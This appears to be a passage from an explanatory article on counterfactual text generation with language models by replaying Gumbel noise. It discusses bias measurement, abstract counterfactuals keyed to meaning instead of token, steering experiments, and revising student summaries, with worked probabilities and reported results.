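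The method can also reveal biases that a comparison of groups would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama generate fictional census records in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same random noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. They measured the direct effect of sex on income by fixing the other attributes listed before income, such as occupation, and the total effect by letting the model regenerate the attributes listed after sex. The total effect varied more from person to person.

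### When the same word means something else

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) objects that these methods always favour the token already observed, whatever it means in the new context. In the paper's example, a language model plays an adventure game by choosing numbered options. It meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the noise makes "2" more likely, so the method observes a cautious choice and predicts a reckless one.

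To solve this, they hold the meaning of the choice fixed instead of the token. They introduce a variable Y for the meaning, here cautious or courageous, and proceed in three steps.

1. Infer the noise in Y from the observed meaning, "cautious".
2. Use that noise to calculate how likely the choice is to be cautious in the new scene.
3. Convert this back into actions by dividing the probability of each meaning among the actions that have it, in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

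Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to lion options 1, 2 and 3, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If step 2 gives a 90% chance of caution, option 1 gets 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.54, option 3 gets 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.36, and option 2 gets the remaining 0.10.

Pona and colleagues repeated the gender-steering experiment on 250 biographies with GPT2-XL, using the person's profession as the meaning. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level replay. In a test on Reddit comments, they changed the last word of the prompt and used the text's emotion as the meaning. With GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with token-level replay.

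These comparisons favour their method because they measure what it is designed to preserve. Whether the profession should stay fixed also depends on whether one wants the direct or the total effect of the steering. Holding it fixed would hide that gender steering turns marketing lecturers into education lecturers. The lion example is more persuasive because the token "2" has no meaning of its own to preserve.

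The abstract method needs only samples from the model, while inferring noise requires the model's score for every token. But the abstract method needs many samples, which take a lot of compute, and a person or another model has to decide which meanings matter.

### Text that people wrote

To test detoxification by steering, a researcher could take a toxic continuation that LLaMA-3-8B wrote, infer its noise, and regenerate it with the same noise and the steering switched on. When Wang and colleagues steered the model, one reply changed from defending a sexist claim to rejecting it. Fixing the noise would help show how much of such a change comes from the steering and how much from a different random draw.

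The method has no true noise to recover from a comment that a person wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) still apply it to human text, to show students how their own work could have earned a better mark. They treat a student's summary as if a language model had written it and infer noise that would have made the model choose those words. They then ask for a higher score in the prompt and replay the noise, multiplied by an adjustable factor. A larger factor keeps the result closer to the student's wording.

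On one set of student summaries, the method's revisions scored 0.39 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.67 for agreement with the intended scores, where 1 is perfect. Showing a language model examples and asking it for a revision gave 0.31 and 0.33 on the same measures. That makes the method useful for teaching, where a revision only has to be better and recognisably similar. But a student doesn't choose words by adding Gumbel noise to a language model's scores, and multiplying the noise by anything other than 1 changes the background.

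The same would be true of the rude complaint about the software update. If we inferred its noise under a model told to be rude, then replayed that noise under a model told to be civil, we would get a civil complaint that probably shares some of the customer's words. The noise would reflect which words the model gave low probability, not how angry the customer was or how many files the customer had lost. A different model would give low probability to different words and could produce a different civil complaint from the same message.
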